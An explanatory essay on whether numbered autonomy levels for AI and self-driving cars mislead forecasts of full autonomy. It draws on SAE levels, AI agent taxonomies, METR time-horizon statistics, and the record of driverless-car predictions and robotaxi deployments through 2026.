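# Do Autonomy Levels Mislead Forecasts of Fully Autonomous AI Agents?

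## What is an autonomy ladder, and how does it become a forecast?

An autonomy ladder is a numbered series of levels that runs from a person doing all of a task to a machine doing all of it unsupervised. Engineers drew up the first one in the 1970s for remotely operated undersea vehicles, and a later one for cars became an industry standard. Since 2023, researchers and companies have published several for artificial intelligence. People also use these ladders to make rough forecasts of when AI will work unsupervised. They note which levels AI has reached and when, and estimate from that how long the remaining ones will take.

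An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps, using tools and acting on the results. For example, a chatbot can explain how to book a train, but an agent looks up the trains, fills in the form, notices if the payment fails and tries again. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026), a survey of how researchers evaluate such systems, points out that the word "agent" has no agreed definition. OpenAI's definition emphasizes that an agent accomplishes tasks independently for its user, while Anthropic's emphasizes that a language model directs its own process and use of tools. The difference matters here because an agent can choose all its own methods and still stop every ten minutes to ask permission.

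Full autonomy, whose arrival date is in dispute, requires much more than either definition. It means doing open-ended work across many domains, to an acceptable standard, with no person watching or correcting.

### The main ladders

The oldest of the ladders comes from Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a review of how people remotely control underwater vehicles and the manipulators and sensors on them. It has ten levels, from manual operation to a machine that performs the whole task without help or direction. The levels described an engineer's options for dividing work between operator and computer, and Sheridan and Verplank thought the fully autonomous option unlikely.

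The best-known ladder is the one for cars. SAE International, an association of engineers, first issued it in 2014. The 2021 revision, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems*, has six levels, numbered 0 to 5. At Level 0 the person does all the driving. At Level 1 the system handles either steering or speed, and at Level 2 it handles both, but the driver has to watch the road constantly. A Level 3 system does all the driving while it is on, but a person must be ready to take over when prompted. At Level 4 the system also handles its own failures, for example by pulling onto the shoulder, so the person can sleep. Levels 1 to 4 apply within an operating domain, the stated conditions in which the system is designed to work, such as motorways only or one city centre at low speed. A Level 5 car has no such limit and can go anywhere on the road that a typically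 skilled driver could reasonably take an ordinary car.

OpenAI showed its staff its own five-level ladder in July 2024. Bloomberg obtained the levels, and Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* (2024) repeated them and compared them to the ones for self-driving cars. The levels are chatbots, "reasoners" that solve problems as well as people do, agents that take actions, innovators that help with invention, and "organizations", AI that can do the work of a whole organization. OpenAI put its own systems at Level 1 at the time and told staff that Level 2 was close. Accounts of Level 3 differ. Axios describes systems that "can take actions", while PYMNTS, a business news site drawing on the same Bloomberg reporting, describes systems that can spend several days acting on a user's behalf. A program that clicks a single button on a web page meets the first description but falls far short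 of the second. Anyone dating when AI "reached Level 3" has to choose between them, and the choice could easily move the date by a year or more.

Researchers at Google DeepMind had published a more elaborate scheme the year before, widely known as "Levels of AGI". AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly an AI at least as capable as a person at most tasks. In *Position*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) rate AI systems on two scales, performance and generality. The performance scale mostly compares systems with skilled adults: a "Competent" system matches at least the median, an "Expert" one the 90th percentile, an "Exceptional" one the 99th, and a "Superhuman" one beats everybody. The generality scale separates systems for one clearly scoped task from systems for a wide range of non-physical tasks. In September 2023 they rated ChatGPT and its rivals as "Emerging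 AGI", the lowest grade for a general AI, even though those systems already wrote short essays and simple code at the Competent level.

The same paper contains a second ladder, for autonomy alone. Its six levels describe AI as absent, then as a tool, a consultant, a collaborator, an expert and finally an "agent", meaning a fully autonomous system. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a paper on how to settle claims about AGI, credits the scheme with explicitly treating autonomy as a separate dimension that plays no part in the performance rating. Readers do miss the distinction; Axios, for example, reported that Google's levels made no reference to autonomy, which is true only of the first table. In that table, "Level 5" means better than every human, while in the second it means unsupervised.

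Finally, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, grade autonomy by the user's role. They describe five ways that one agent, with a fixed model and fixed tools, could handle the same request for help in understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. An *operator* plans and does the research, while the agent suggests search terms and summarizes reports on demand. A *collaborator* splits the work with the agent and can take over its share at any moment. A *consultant* comments on the agent's plan and drafts but no longer edits them directly. An *approver* hears from the agent only when it is stuck, needs a password or needs approval for a consequential action. An *observer* can only read the activity log and press an emergency off-switch.

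| Ladder | Levels | What the levels grade | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sheridan and Verplank | 1–10 | Division of work between operator and computer | The machine does the whole task unaided |
| SAE International | 0–5 | Who drives and who handles failures, within which operating domain | The car drives itself wherever a person could |
| OpenAI, 2024 | 1–5 | Kind of work the AI can do | The AI does an organization's work |
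| Morris and colleagues, performance | 0–5 | Skill relative to people | The AI outperforms all humans |
| Morris and colleagues, autonomy | 0–5 | Style of interaction between person and AI | The AI acts without continuous oversight |
| Feng and colleagues | 1–5 | The user's role | The user can only watch or switch off |

OpenAI's levels and the DeepMind performance scale don't grade how much a person has to be involved, so strictly speaking they aren't autonomy ladders, although people read them as if they were.

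### Capability, reliability, permission and deployment

Much of the confusion comes from packing four different facts about a system into one number.

Capability is what an agent can do at least some of the time, and one success is enough to demonstrate it. Reliability is how often and how consistently the agent does what it is capable of, and under what range of conditions. Permission is what the people responsible for the agent let it do without asking. Deployment is what the agent actually does for real users. An agent can score high on any one of these and low on another.

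The gap between capability and permission is the easiest to see, because some organizations now record it. *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes an ExxonMobil framework that gives every AI system two grades: a capability level from C1 to C5 and an allowed autonomy level from A1 to A5. The capability level limits how much autonomy a system can be allowed. Reviewers then consider how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it and who would answer for it, and lower the allowed level until the risk is acceptable. One of the company's systems finds gaps in drilling data, diagnoses the cause and launches a repair job. It rates C4, which would allow it to work towards a goal with nobody supervising the steps. The company runs it at A3, under a supervisor who approves consequential actions, because a bad repair job can corrupt the data systems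 downstream. Another system helps engineers interpret about 20,000 field reports a year. It rates C3 but runs at A2, where it may only advise, because an engineer who installs the wrong equipment down a well can't undo the mistake.

Neither system would need to become more capable to move up a level. Zheng and colleagues state that the company could run the data system at A2 or A3 without reassessing its capability. Feng and colleagues argue more generally that autonomy is a design decision, and define it as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without user involvement. By this definition, a very capable agent has little autonomy if its developer makes it check in before every action, and a simple one has a lot if it runs calculations in the background all day unsupervised. This complicates forecasting, because if a company can raise an agent's level by changing a setting,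 the date the level rises depends partly on the company's choices.

The level of autonomy depends on capability as well as choice. Morris and colleagues write that progress in capability "unlocks" higher levels of autonomy but doesn't determine them. They expect full autonomy to become workable around Exceptional AGI, and they add that an agent at that level needs the skill of recognizing when to consult a human.

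Deployment can also lag behind capability because a system is hard to use. "Levels of AGI" rated DALL-E 2, an early image generator, as Expert in principle but perhaps only Competent in practice, since most people couldn't write the prompts that got the best out of it. In SAE International's driving standard, a level need not describe deployment at all. Manufacturers assign levels according to design intent, and the standard holds that no complete set of tests could verify them. A prototype intended for Level 4 counts as Level 4 even while a test driver sits behind the wheel and takes over when necessary. Each time the driver takes over is an intervention, which means any correction, takeover or rescue by a person while the system is working. The level stays the same however many interventions there are.

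The ladders handle reliability worst, and most of them leave it out. Feng and colleagues come closest to including it. They propose testing an agent's level by running it on a set of tasks with no help, then adding human involvement step by step until its success rate passes some threshold. But they don't specify the threshold, and the agent's level depends on it. An agent that succeeds alone on 85% of the tasks would rate Level 5 if the threshold were 80%, but a lower level if it were 99%.

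Three terms help describe reliability more exactly. A *time horizon* is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would take, that an agent completes with a stated probability, usually 50% or 80%. An agent with a 50% time horizon of four hours succeeds about half the time on tasks that would take a skilled person four hours, and its 80% horizon is shorter. A *nine* is a tenfold cut in the failure rate. Going from 90% success to 99.9% adds two nines, because failures fall from one in ten attempts to one in a thousand. The *long tail* is the set of situations that are each rare but together common enough to cause many of the failures. If a thousand odd situations each come up once in ten thousand tasks, about one task in ten will involve one of them, and a supervisor may never see the same one twice.

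### From levels to dates

An autonomy ladder becomes a forecast when someone estimates a pace from the intervals between the dates on which AI reached Levels 1, 2 and 3, then infers that Levels 4 and 5 should follow at about the same pace.

If the first three levels of an invented ladder arrived in 2022, 2024 and 2026, the same two-year spacing would put Level 4 in 2028 and Level 5, full autonomy, in 2030. People seldom state this reasoning so explicitly, but a numbered list encourages it. When OpenAI's levels came out, Goldman (2024) wrote in *OpenAI announced a new scale to track AI progress* that they might seem to imply "a slow, steady progression", though the company could just as well skip a level or two. Companies also encourage this reasoning when they attach dates to successive degrees of independence, as OpenAI did with its goals of an AI research intern and then a fully automated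 researcher.

The designers of the ladders mostly did not intend them for forecasting. SAE International calls its levels "nominal, rather than ordinal", meaning that the numbers are names and do not indicate technical sophistication or order of deployment. Indeed, driverless shuttles on enclosed airport tracks, which count as Level 4, were running decades before anyone sold a Level 3 car. Ladders also have good uses that involve no dates. For example, *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) uses Feng's five roles to sort a company's agents by risk, and puts any agent whose user is only an observer in the highest class. This method works whether or not the roles are evenly spaced.

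A date does depend on spacing, and on something else too. The time it takes to get from one level to the next is the work required divided by the speed at which people (and, increasingly, AI systems) get that work done:

time for a step = work in the step ÷ speed of progress

Extrapolating from past intervals assumes that this ratio stays constant. On the invented ladder, each step took two years. Suppose the step from Level 4 to Level 5 requires five times as much work as each earlier step. At the same speed, it takes ten years, and full autonomy comes in 2038 instead of 2030. If progress has also become five times faster by then, the naive forecast is right, but only because the two changes cancel out. If progress has become ten times faster, full autonomy comes in 2029, a year earlier than forecast.

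The charge that autonomy ladders mislead forecasters contains three claims, and someone could accept one and reject the others. The least controversial is that the levels are unevenly spaced, with some steps requiring much more work than others. Morris and colleagues warn that the rate of progression between their own levels may be nonlinear.

Another claim is that the resulting error is optimistic, so full autonomy arrives later than the ladder suggests. Uneven spacing doesn't establish this. The hard steps would also have to come late, and progress would have to speed up too little to offset them. Morris and colleagues also raise the opposite possibility, that a system that acquires the ability to learn new skills may reach the next level sooner. Past forecasts have erred in both directions, with well-known ones predicting driverless cars too early and a number of others predicting AI advances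 too late.

The remaining claim is that the error is large. Every long-range forecast is somewhat wrong, and if full autonomy came in 2031 instead of 2030 on the invented ladder, nobody would blame the ladder. But if it came in 2038, a company that had planned to dismiss its supervisors in 2030 would need them for eight more years, and a government that had expected four years to write its rules would have had twelve.

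## Are the levels evenly spaced?

Nobody has shown that the levels are evenly spaced. At best, the numbers on an autonomy ladder give the order of the levels, not the distances between them. In a marathon, similarly, the runner in second place may finish one second behind the winner and ten minutes ahead of the runner in third.

### Order and distance

Statisticians call numbers like these an ordinal scale. On an interval scale, equal gaps between numbers represent equal differences in what is being measured. In Celsius, for example, going from 20 to 30 degrees is as much warming as going from 70 to 80. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* that saying how fast AI is progressing, or whether progress is speeding up, requires an interval scale. "Half a level a year" is a claim about how fast AI is progressing.

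As Hand explains in *Statistics and Theory of Measurement* (1996), people can legitimately record a length in inches or centimetres, and the psychologist S. S. Stevens argued for using only statistics that switching between them leaves unchanged. On an ordinal scale, any renumbering that keeps the order is legitimate.

If Levels 1, 2 and 3 of an invented ladder arrive in years 2, 4 and 6, a straight line through those points reaches Level 4 in year 8 and Level 5 in year 10. If the five levels are renumbered 1, 4, 9, 16 and 25, which keeps them in the same order, the best-fitting straight line reaches the fourth level around year 9.7 and the fifth around year 14.2, although nothing about the technology has changed. A suitable curve would give years 8 and 10 again, but the ladder provides no reason to prefer the curve to the line. "Level 3 came after Level 2" passes Stevens's test because renumbering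 doesn't affect the order, but the trend line fails because its forecast depends on the numbers chosen.

The forecast depends on how hard each level is to reach, which the level numbers don't measure. Suppose difficulty had a proper unit and AI progressed by 0.5 units a year. If levels 1, 2 and 3 were at 1, 2 and 3 units, AI would reach them in years 2, 4 and 6. At that rate, the dates for the last two levels would depend entirely on how difficult those levels are.

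| Difficulty of Levels 4 and 5 | Level 4 arrives | Level 5 arrives |
|---|---|---|
| 4 and 5 units (even spacing) | Year 8 | Year 10 |
| 6 and 15 units | Year 12 | Year 30 |
| 3.2 and 3.4 units | Year 6.4 | Year 6.8 |

In year 6, a forecaster has the same record in all three worlds. If the forecaster assumes the levels are evenly spaced, they will predict Level 5 in year 10. That is 20 years too early in the second world and about three years too late in the third. So the forecaster can't tell from the levels alone whether the prediction is too early or too late.

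Year 6 has already come, so Level 5 can't arrive before then. The forecast can therefore be at most four years too late, but it could be too early by any amount. That makes the possible error much larger if the forecast is too early, but it doesn't make a forecast that is too early more likely than one that is too late.

A trend line also passes through points between levels, which have no meaning. In year 7, the line on the invented ladder is at Level 3.5. SAE International explicitly rules out fractional levels, giving 2.5 and 4.7 as examples, because each level defines who does what. A car that can pull itself over safely after most failures, but sometimes needs the driver, is still Level 3, because the driver still has to be ready. Engineers could raise the share of failures that the car handles from 10% to 99% without changing its level. A much smaller improvement might then take it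 to Level 4. A forecaster who looked only at levels would see years of stagnation followed by a sudden jump.

The driving levels don't run in order of difficulty either, because each number combines the person's role with the operating domain. The standard merges these two separate things "for simplicity". A Level 3 car that must handle traffic and bad weather on open roads can therefore be harder to build than a Level 4 airport shuttle. Reading the levels as steps in difficulty is still somewhat understandable, since the standard describes its categories as providing "a step-wise progression through the levels".

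### The top level

Careful spacing of the lower levels would still leave a problem at the top, where the highest level often requires something different in kind.

Below Level 5, a carmaker can always make the task easier by shrinking the operating domain. A car that can't handle snow can stay in the garage when it snows and still count as Level 4. The 2018 Scientific American opinion piece *To Make Autonomous Vehicles Safe, We Have to Rethink "Autonomous" and "Safe"* points out that a monorail is also fully autonomous, but nobody would be impressed if General Motors declared victory with a high-tech subway car. It concludes that every level covers a wide range of systems, and that Level 4 covers the widest.

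At Level 5, a company can no longer restrict the domain. Suppose that ten yes-or-no conditions describe a road, such as whether it is dark, wet or under repair, giving 1,024 possible combinations. If a company fixes seven of them, say by running only on dry days in one well-mapped district, its car has to handle only eight combinations, while a Level 5 car has to handle all 1,024. The count exaggerates the extra work, because a car that copes with rain and with darkness will often cope with both together, but it does show how much of the difficulty a restricted service can avoid. SAE International mostly adopted existing German levels, but it added this unrestricted category, which had no German equivalent.

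Even a Level 5 car may pull over and wait out a white-out snowstorm or a flooded road that would stop a skilled driver. A car that handles every American road but stays out of Canada for legal reasons still qualifies. SAE International includes these allowances because the literal requirement "might otherwise be impossible to achieve". Unlike the maker of a Level 4 car, who chooses the conditions it will drive in, the maker of a Level 5 car has to accept whatever conditions drivers encounter.

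Full autonomy for AI agents changes the task in the same way. An agent that matches invoices to payments for one company may run unsupervised because its work is narrow. Once the work is open-ended, the developer can no longer exclude the awkward cases. In *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"*, Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues (2013) give the example of a thermostat, which runs a house's heating well without supervision but wasn't designed to work outdoors in Antarctica. They add that no person is competent in every task and situation. That is a reason to define full autonomy by an acceptable standard of work, as people do for human employees, rather than by success at everything.

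On some ladders, the highest level requires no such widening. Feng and colleagues grade only the user's role, so a developer can produce a Level 5 agent by giving the user only an activity log and an off-switch. They think the risks of such agents may outweigh the benefits in most cases, and suggest that one place they could be justified is a closed environment, such as a simulation, where mistakes can't affect the outside world. A Level 5 agent in a simulation could exist long before one that a company would let deal with customers unsupervised. Forecasts of "Level 5 agents" can therefore refer to events many years apart.

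The pace of the earlier steps is weak evidence of how long the last one will take, because developers achieved those steps partly by choosing easy conditions, which the last step doesn't allow. The last step could still be quick, since a single advance might help in hundreds of conditions and let developers drop many restrictions at once.

### Engineers' objections to levels

Some engineers doubt that the levels are even in order. Bradshaw and colleagues split autonomy into self-sufficiency (a machine's ability to take care of itself) and self-directedness (its freedom from outside control). NASA's early Mars rovers had more self-sufficiency than self-directedness. They could do a good deal by themselves, but failure would have been so costly that a large team of engineers micromanaged them. A crude robot let loose by its owners on work far beyond its abilities would have more self-directedness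 than the rovers but less self-sufficiency. Which machine has the higher level of autonomy depends on how much weight each part receives, so the question has no definite answer.

Bradshaw and colleagues were responding to a 2012 report from a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the US Department of Defense. The task force, made up of retired senior officers, technologists and academics, unanimously found definitions of autonomy levels irrelevant to the problems it had studied, and recommended that the department abandon the debate over them. Its main complaint was that planners had turned Sheridan's descriptive levels into milestones on development roadmaps, mistakenly treating them as "scaffolds of increasing difficulty".

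The task force also objected that a machine rarely operates at one level. A mission consists of many functions, often running at the same time, and the operator and computer can share each one differently. Similarly, a coding agent might fix bugs without asking, wait for approval before changing the live product, and leave its user to decide what to build. SAE International deals with this by grading each feature of a car separately, so one car can offer Level 1 cruise control, Level 2 assistance on highways, Level 3 driving in traffic jams and Level 4 valet parking. The date on which this car reached Level 4 would therefore be only the date on which it gained valet parking.

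These critics wrote for people designing military robots, and they based part of their case on the view that people supervise every machine to some degree. That was a fair description of the machines of 2012, but it is poor evidence about what AI agents will be able to do. Their objection to treating levels as milestones does not depend on that view.

### A measured scale of difficulty

The best estimate of spacing for AI agents uses task length instead of levels. METR, a research non-profit, timed professional engineers on a set of software tasks and gave the same tasks to AI agents. From the results it calculates each agent's time horizon, the length of task the agent can complete, measured by how long the task takes a professional. METR's chart shows these horizons growing exponentially. Its scale gives every tenfold increase the same height, so a reader naturally assumes that going from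 3 minutes to 30 is as big an advance as going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

Nguyen and Fithian (2026) tested that assumption in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, using METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AIs. The tasks include looking up a fact, implementing a function and training a classifier. Typically, about four engineers attempted each task, and METR averaged the times of those who succeeded. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no usable timings and relied on an expert's estimate.

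Their method comes from item-response theory, the statistics behind standardized tests. An examiner with a new exam knows neither how able the students are nor how hard the questions are, but can estimate both from the record of who answered what correctly. Here the AIs are the students and the tasks are the questions. In simplified form, the model is:

log-odds of success = ability of the AI − β × difficulty of the task

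difficulty of the task = f(human time) + effect of the task's family + remainder

The log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio of the chance of success to the chance of failure, and β is a constant that all the AIs share. A family is a group of similar tasks, which tend to be easy or hard together. The remainder allows unrelated tasks of the same length to differ in difficulty.

The function f converts human time into difficulty for an AI. METR's usual analysis in effect makes f a straight line on a logarithmic scale, so every tenfold increase in human time adds the same amount of difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian instead used a monotone spline, a curve that can bend but never turn downwards, and let the data determine its shape.

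The curve was close to straight over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. On average, a task that takes a person half an hour is barely harder for an AI than one that takes two minutes. The jump from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than the jump from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold.

To check that the bend wasn't an accident of fitting, Nguyen and Fithian divided the 79 task families into five groups and predicted the results in each group from a model fitted to the other four. Their model and a simpler one with the same kind of curve both scored better than the straight-line version on all 12 measures of accuracy. Most of the gain came from AIs with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. The three versions give nearly the same results for the strongest AIs, so the correction changes estimates for earlier AI agents more than for current ones.

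This is a real case of uneven spacing, and the later step was harder. If AI ability had risen steadily, someone who timed the increase from 3 to 30 minutes and expected the next tenfold increase to take as long would have been too optimistic. But the unevenness didn't stop the overall trend, and Nguyen and Fithian do not challenge the exponential growth in METR's chart.

The longest tasks take a person about 30 hours, and Nguyen and Fithian see no reason in advance why longer ones should continue the straight part of the curve. The curve could flatten again, which would make the next tenfold increase in task length easy, or it could steepen. An agent at the top level, full autonomy, would have to manage projects lasting weeks or months, well outside the measured range. The tasks are also all software tasks. When METR tried the same approach on understanding videos, the time a person needed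 was a poor guide to whether an AI would succeed. Nobody has yet worked out where any set of autonomy levels would fall on this curve.

Lewis's deeper objection is that the intervals on such scales come partly from the statistician's assumptions. Lewis calls the result "the right ruler for the wrong thing", because models of this type measure the odds of completing the tasks in the test, and those odds could bear almost any increasing relationship to general capability.

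The size of an advance depends heavily on the scale used to measure it. The 50% time horizon of Anthropic's Claude models rose from 293 minutes for Opus 4.5 to 719 for its successor, Opus 4.6. In minutes, that gain was larger than all AI progress up to Opus 4.5. In doublings, it was about 1.3, compared with more than six from GPT-4 (4 minutes) to Opus 4.5. Lewis finds the first reading absurd, and most people would agree, but both readings use the same figures.

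The right spacing may also depend on the job. Lewis suggests that for an autopilot, almost all the value may come from removing the last fraction of a percent of failures. For scientific discovery, an AI that succeeds only occasionally could be transformative. An agent with a given test score might therefore be most of the way to full autonomy in one kind of work and far from it in another.

### What levels are good for

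The case for keeping levels is that most of their uses don't require equal spacing. SAE International says the levels are meant to clarify the driver's role, settle which systems a law or standard covers, help engineers write specifications, and give everyone a stable shorthand. Officials have found them useful for such purposes. The US Department of Transportation and its road safety agency adopted SAE's standard, according to Machine Design's *SAE's 6 Levels of Self-Driving Cars*. A tenth-anniversary retrospective, *SAE J3016 as a Learning Device for the Driving Automation Community* (2024), credits the levels with giving the field a common terminology to learn with, and notes that later editions of the standard paid more attention to the people involved.

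The law professor Bryant Walker Smith describes the levels as a carmaker's promise to the user that the system will do certain things under certain conditions. In Stanford CIS's *The Way We Talk About Autonomy Is a Lie, and That's Dangerous*, Smith adds that the company has to communicate those abilities and limits while the car is driving, not just in an owner's manual. Such a promise needs a sharp boundary because drivers have to know whether they may stop watching the road, and "Level 2.5" wouldn't tell them. All-or-nothing categories are therefore useful for this purpose, even though they make the levels a bad measure of progress.

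Regulators of AI agents could use levels in the same way. Feng and colleagues propose "autonomy certificates", which would state the highest level at which an agent may operate. A developer would submit the agent, and evidence that it stays within that level, to an outside body such as a government institute or a non-profit. The body would run its own private tests before issuing the certificate. The developer would have to renew the certificate after giving the agent a new tool or moving it to a new environment, because either change could alter when the agent asks for help. A regulator could require stricter tests of long-term planning for agents at Levels 4 and 5 without knowing how the gap between those levels compares with the gap between Levels 2 and 3.

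Levels can help forecasters who use them one at a time. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* recommends tracking important milestones directly instead of combining them into an overall number, and a well-defined level can serve as such a milestone. To estimate when agents will reach it, a forecaster would look at what agents still get wrong at that level and how quickly those failures are disappearing, and would rely much less on when agents reached the earlier levels.

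## What happened when self-driving cars were forecast by levels?

Most of the best-known target dates for driverless cars passed without any driverless cars appearing, and the industry then reached the levels out of order. By late 2026, Level 4 taxis were carrying paying passengers in more than a dozen American cities, carmakers were withdrawing their few Level 3 features, and nobody had built a Level 5 car.

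### Forecasts and outcomes

In April 2019 Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, told investors that the company would have a million cars on the road the following year that were reliable enough that nobody would need to pay attention. The investor Kai-Fu Lee promised to eat the cars if there were a million of them by the end of 2020. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist and long-standing sceptic, predicted that there would be no driverless Tesla taxis on 31 December 2020. He counted only taxis that had no safety driver, let a paying member of the public choose the destination, and ran on ordinary streets in ordinary traffic.

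Brooks also reported earlier forecasts by Musk and by Chris Urmson, who had led Google's self-driving project (now Waymo) and then ran the start-up Aurora. A reader replied with more of Urmson's forecasts, taken from interviews.

| Who and when | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Musk, 2015 | "Complete autonomy" by 2017, with regulators' approval a year later | Tesla owners still had to supervise in late 2026 |
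| Musk, 2016 | A Tesla can drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by 2017 | Not done by May 2019 |
| Musk, 2017 | Owners can safely sleep in their cars in about two years | Tesla owners still had to supervise in late 2026 |
| Urmson, before 2019 | Driverless cars so common by 2020 that Urmson's son needs no licence (a hope more than a forecast) | Hardly any driverless cars in 2020 |
| Musk, 2019 | A million cars that need no attention by 2020 | None |
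| Brooks, 2019 | No driverless Tesla taxis at the end of 2020 | Correct |
| Urmson, 2019 | Tens of thousands of self-driving vehicles within five years | Waymo had about 2,000 in August 2025 |
| Urmson, 2019 | Small deployments within five years, then 30 to 50 years of gradual spread | First half correct, second half undecided |

All four of Musk's forecasts put the target one or two years away, and all four were wrong. They aren't a fair sample of the field, because Brooks was arguing that people expected too much too soon, and Musk had cars to sell. Urmson's record is more informative. Urmson knew the technology as well as anyone and had become much more cautious by 2019, yet still seems to have overestimated the size of the fleets about tenfold.

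The sceptics made mistakes too. Brooks thought that capable self-driving cars would probably need "all sorts of changes to infrastructure", along with communication between vehicles, but Waymo's taxis now drive on ordinary streets. In May 2019, Brooks observed that scepticism was becoming the common wisdom. Waymo began taking the safety drivers out of its cars the next year, so anyone who had concluded by then that driverless taxis were decades away was soon proved wrong.

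Musk's and Urmson's missed forecasts show directly that people were too optimistic about driverless cars. They are only indirect evidence that autonomy ladders mislead, and it is unclear how strong that evidence is, because neither man, as quoted, worked out a date from the spacing of the levels. The ladder did suggest an order of arrival, from Level 3 to Level 4 to Level 5, and a final destination, but both the order and the destination turned out to be poor guides.

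### Driverless services in late 2026

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, runs the largest American robotaxi service. Compton (2026), in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*, reported that openings in Denver, San Diego and Tampa that September brought it to 14 cities. The blogger Herger (2026), in *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*, counts 13 metropolitan areas and reproduces Bloomberg's estimates for most of them. By those estimates, Waymo had more than 1,200 cars around San Francisco, over 900 in Los Angeles and over 500 in Phoenix, but only dozens in some of the newer cities. The estimates total at least 3,600 cars working in about 3,900 square kilometres, which is roughly 0.04% of the country's land but home to a much larger share of its people.

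Waymo's service is still spreading. In October, the company opened its app to everyone in San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa, according to its *From the road* (2026). Later that month, it was adding nearly 250 square miles (about 650 square kilometres) across five areas within a week, according to Lambert's *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* (2026).

By June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel in the five areas for which the company publishes figures. Waymo compares their crashes with those of human drivers on similar streets, adjusting for where in each city its taxis drive most. By this comparison, its cars had 82% fewer crashes that injured anyone and 95% fewer that caused a serious injury or death (about three, compared with about 58 expected for human drivers).

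Those are a company's figures about its own product, but an outside study by researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), points the same way. Driverless companies must report even slight contact, while human drivers often report nothing, so the researchers read the description of each crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. On that basis, Waymo's driverless cars crashed 68% less often per mile than people driving in the same areas and years, and ran into the back of another vehicle 91% less often.

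The advantage varied a lot by city. ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026) gives reductions of 76% in Phoenix and 71% in Los Angeles, but only 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, Waymo's rate was slightly worse than the human rate, which the institute attributed to too few miles. A Chinese summary of the study, 快科技's *IIHS权威认证！Waymo自动驾驶事故率比人类低68%* (2026), lists further limits. The data covered about 50 million miles between 2021 and 2024, none of them on freeways. Half of Waymo's crashes happened on streets with speed limits below 25 miles per hour, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. The cars were also empty for almost half their miles, so fewer people were inside to be hurt. The evidence is strong that Waymo drives more safely than people within its operating domain, but it is little help in predicting how the cars would do elsewhere.

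Waymo's taxis meet all three of Brooks's conditions, yet people still help them. A car that can't work out which lane to take, for example, can stop and ask a remote worker, who picks a lane or sketches a path. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, found 161,824 remote assistance stops in California's official data for the third quarter of 2026. That is about four per 100 rides, or one per 200 miles. The rate per mile was the same as in the previous quarter, so remote help grew in proportion to the miles driven.

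Each of these stops is an intervention, so even a Level 4 taxi doesn't run without a person watching or correcting it. Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022, said in an October 2025 interview that the industry hadn't removed the person but had "moved them to somewhere where you can't see them". That exaggerates Waymo's reliance on people, since someone who answers one question every 200 miles does far less than a driver. Karpathy also said he didn't know how Waymo's system works.

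Tesla's robotaxi service started later than Waymo's and is much smaller. In August 2026, *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* (Bonk, 2026) reported only that the Austin fleet appeared to be running without supervision. Tesla's robotaxis had driven 380,000 miles without a safety monitor in the car by late July and more than a million by 3 September, according to James (2026), in *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million*. By the end of September the total was nearly 3.2 million kilometres, or about two million miles, according to a Chinese report on Tesla's quarterly results, *特斯拉加速切割“旧故事”，马斯克回应“FSD入华* (苏, 2026). That is less than a hundredth of Waymo's total. In November, Fort Worth became the seventh city with the service, after Austin, Dallas, Houston, Miami, Orlando and Tampa, according to *特斯拉Robotaxi沃斯堡上线，无安全员服务开启* (IT之家, 2026).

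### The order in which the levels arrived

Most people who use automated driving today use Level 2. Tesla's supervised system alone had 1.74 million active subscriptions in the third quarter of 2026, up 67% in a year, according to 苏. If products followed the order of the levels, the next would be a Level 3 car, which lets drivers look away until it alerts them to take over. Mercedes and BMW both sold such systems in Europe but have since pulled back.

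BMW left its Level 3 system out of the updated 7 Series because few customers wanted it, but is still developing the technology (Padeanu 2026, *BMW Admits People Aren't Interested In Level 3 Autonomous Driving*). Mercedes paused its Level 3 system after finding it too limited for real conditions, and doesn't expect to have fully autonomous cars before 2030, according to Auto24's *Mercedes-Benz раптово відмовився від просунутого автопілота у нових авто в США*. Stellantis, which owns Peugeot and Jeep, announced in February 2025 that its system was ready to install, then shelved it before any customer could buy it.

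快科技's *三大车企巨头集体撤退！L3自动驾驶要凉* (2026) gives the commercial reasons three major carmakers retreated from Level 3. A Level 3 system is expensive, works only in narrow conditions and gets little use. It also makes the carmaker responsible for some of the driving, so the company has to pay for backup equipment and extensive testing, and take on legal risk. All three carmakers shifted their effort to better Level 2 systems, which work on more roads and leave the driver responsible.

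A taxi company can handle the same constraints more easily. It can keep its cars in one district, while a car buyer wants to drive from home to any destination. It can also spread the cost of expensive sensors over thousands of rides. And because a Level 4 taxi never hands the driving back to a passenger at short notice, its designers avoid one of the hardest problems of Level 3. For a company able to restrict where its cars go, Level 4 was a better business than Level 3 and arguably an easier product to build, even though it ranks higher on the scale.

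No Level 5 car exists yet, and some in the industry doubt that one ever will. John Krafcik, then head of Waymo, told technology conferences in 2017 that "Fully self-driving cars are here". A year later, he told a Wall Street Journal panel that Level 5 might never happen and that autonomy would always have some constraint. The two statements are compatible if the first was about Level 4, but few listeners would have understood it that way.

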